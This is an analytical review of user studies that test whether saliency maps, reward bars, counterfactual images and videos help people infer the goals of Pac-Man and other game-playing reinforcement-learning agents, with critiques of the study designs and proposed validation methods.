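Each explanation received 400 answers, about 100 per goal. These are the percentages of correct answers overall and the number of correct answers for each goal:

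| Explanation | Overall | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the result for saliency maps is no different from guessing. For every agent, the most common answer from people with maps was wrong. Towers takes this as a sign that people systematically misread the maps, because people and the network rely on different features. That doesn't follow from the numbers, because if people had ignored the maps and just tended to avoid "die", which they chose only 75 times out of 400, their answers would still vary this much between agents about one time in five.

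Participants felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers with saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct.

The chart of expected rewards is the closest of the four to reward bars, but it splits the value by time rather than by kind of reward. It clearly helped people identify only the agent whose goal was to die. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone. For the other three agents, people were right about 30% of the time, compared with the 33% they would get by ruling out "die" and guessing among the remaining goals.

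The video's success is little evidence about explanations of a network's computation, because the video showed the agent's past behaviour. A viewer who sees Pac-Man chase ghosts can guess its goal without knowing anything about the network. The test was also hard for explanations of a single action. On nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best action, so viewers could not tell them apart by that action alone.

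Towers and colleagues published this survey in October 2025. They knew of only two earlier surveys about an agent's longer-term aims, Septon and colleagues' and *GANterfactual-RL*. They say all three surveys found poor performance despite high confidence. That doesn't accurately describe the study with reward bars, in which people did much better with the bars but didn't feel correspondingly more confident or satisfied.

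### Right answers from faulty explanations

*GANterfactual-RL* provides the best evidence that an unfaithful explanation can still accompany better answers from viewers. It tested counterfactual images, which are altered game screens meant to show what would make the agent choose a different action. When the three Pac-Man agents were given these images, those from an older method produced the intended action only 20% to 28% of the time, compared with 46% to 59% for those from the new method.

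People could score up to 3 points for naming the most important object for each agent. They averaged 0.8 with no images, 1.18 with the older images and 1.65 with the new ones. The researchers had expected the older images to mislead people. The images may have helped simply by drawing attention to objects that often changed.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed participants who never looked at the images, a check that nobody in the group without images could fail. They kept all 30 people in that group but only 28 and 23 in the other two. Even so, the result is a reason not to use viewers' success to validate an explanation. The same caution applies to *RACCER* (2023), which also asked people about the preferences of two agents trained on different rewards, to compare two methods for making counterfactuals.

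People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. In pilot studies for the 2021 experiment, some viewers thought an agent was good when its map had bright patches all over the screen, because it seemed to consider more, but the agent had not yet learned what was important.

A simple control would show whether viewers use the content of an explanation. Some participants would unknowingly get maps or bars from a different agent on the same screen. If they named the original agent's goal as often as participants who got the correct maps or bars, the content of the explanation could not be what helped viewers.

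### Using the training reward as an answer key

One can also compare the explanation directly with the known reward, without viewers. This is easiest for reward bars. If an agent has a component for blue ghosts but its designer sets the reward for eating them to zero, the correct ghost bar is 0 for every action in every state. For components with a nonzero reward, one can let the agent play on and compare the bar with the reward it collects.

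Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people what an agent is trying to do in its next few actions, which is easier to relate to a single decision than the agent's final goal is. The same question could test the bars. If the ghost bar is by far the largest, the agent should usually go on to eat a ghost.

The training reward is a less direct check on heatmaps than on bars. In the corridor with locked doors, one could train a second agent for which the gold is worth nothing. Its correct bars for going right are 0 for gold and −1.8 for the hazard, so it goes left to the exit. If the gold's position doesn't indicate where the hazard or exit is, the second agent doesn't need the gold's pixels, so a map that is equally bright over the gold for both agents is suspect. Moving the gold and checking whether the second agent's bars change would show whether the map is wrong or the network has learned to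 depend on the gold unnecessarily.

The rule that only rewarded objects should be bright fails in Ms. Pac-Man, because ghosts can matter to an agent rewarded only for power pills. Huber and colleagues suggested in 2021 that agents that differ in something other than their goals might be better for testing saliency maps. *GANterfactual-RL* included such a pair in Space Invaders, one normal agent and one that could not see the player's laser cannon. In a published example, the method changed the cannon for the normal agent but not for the other. A saliency map for the second agent should likewise be dark over the cannon, whatever rewards the agent learned from.

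Two networks trained on the same reward can rely on different parts of the screen because they started from different random weights. To compare heatmaps between agents, one would therefore train several agents for each reward and check whether a simple program can sort their maps by reward. This program would have to be more accurate than one that receives only the agents' chosen actions, since those actions may already reveal the goal.
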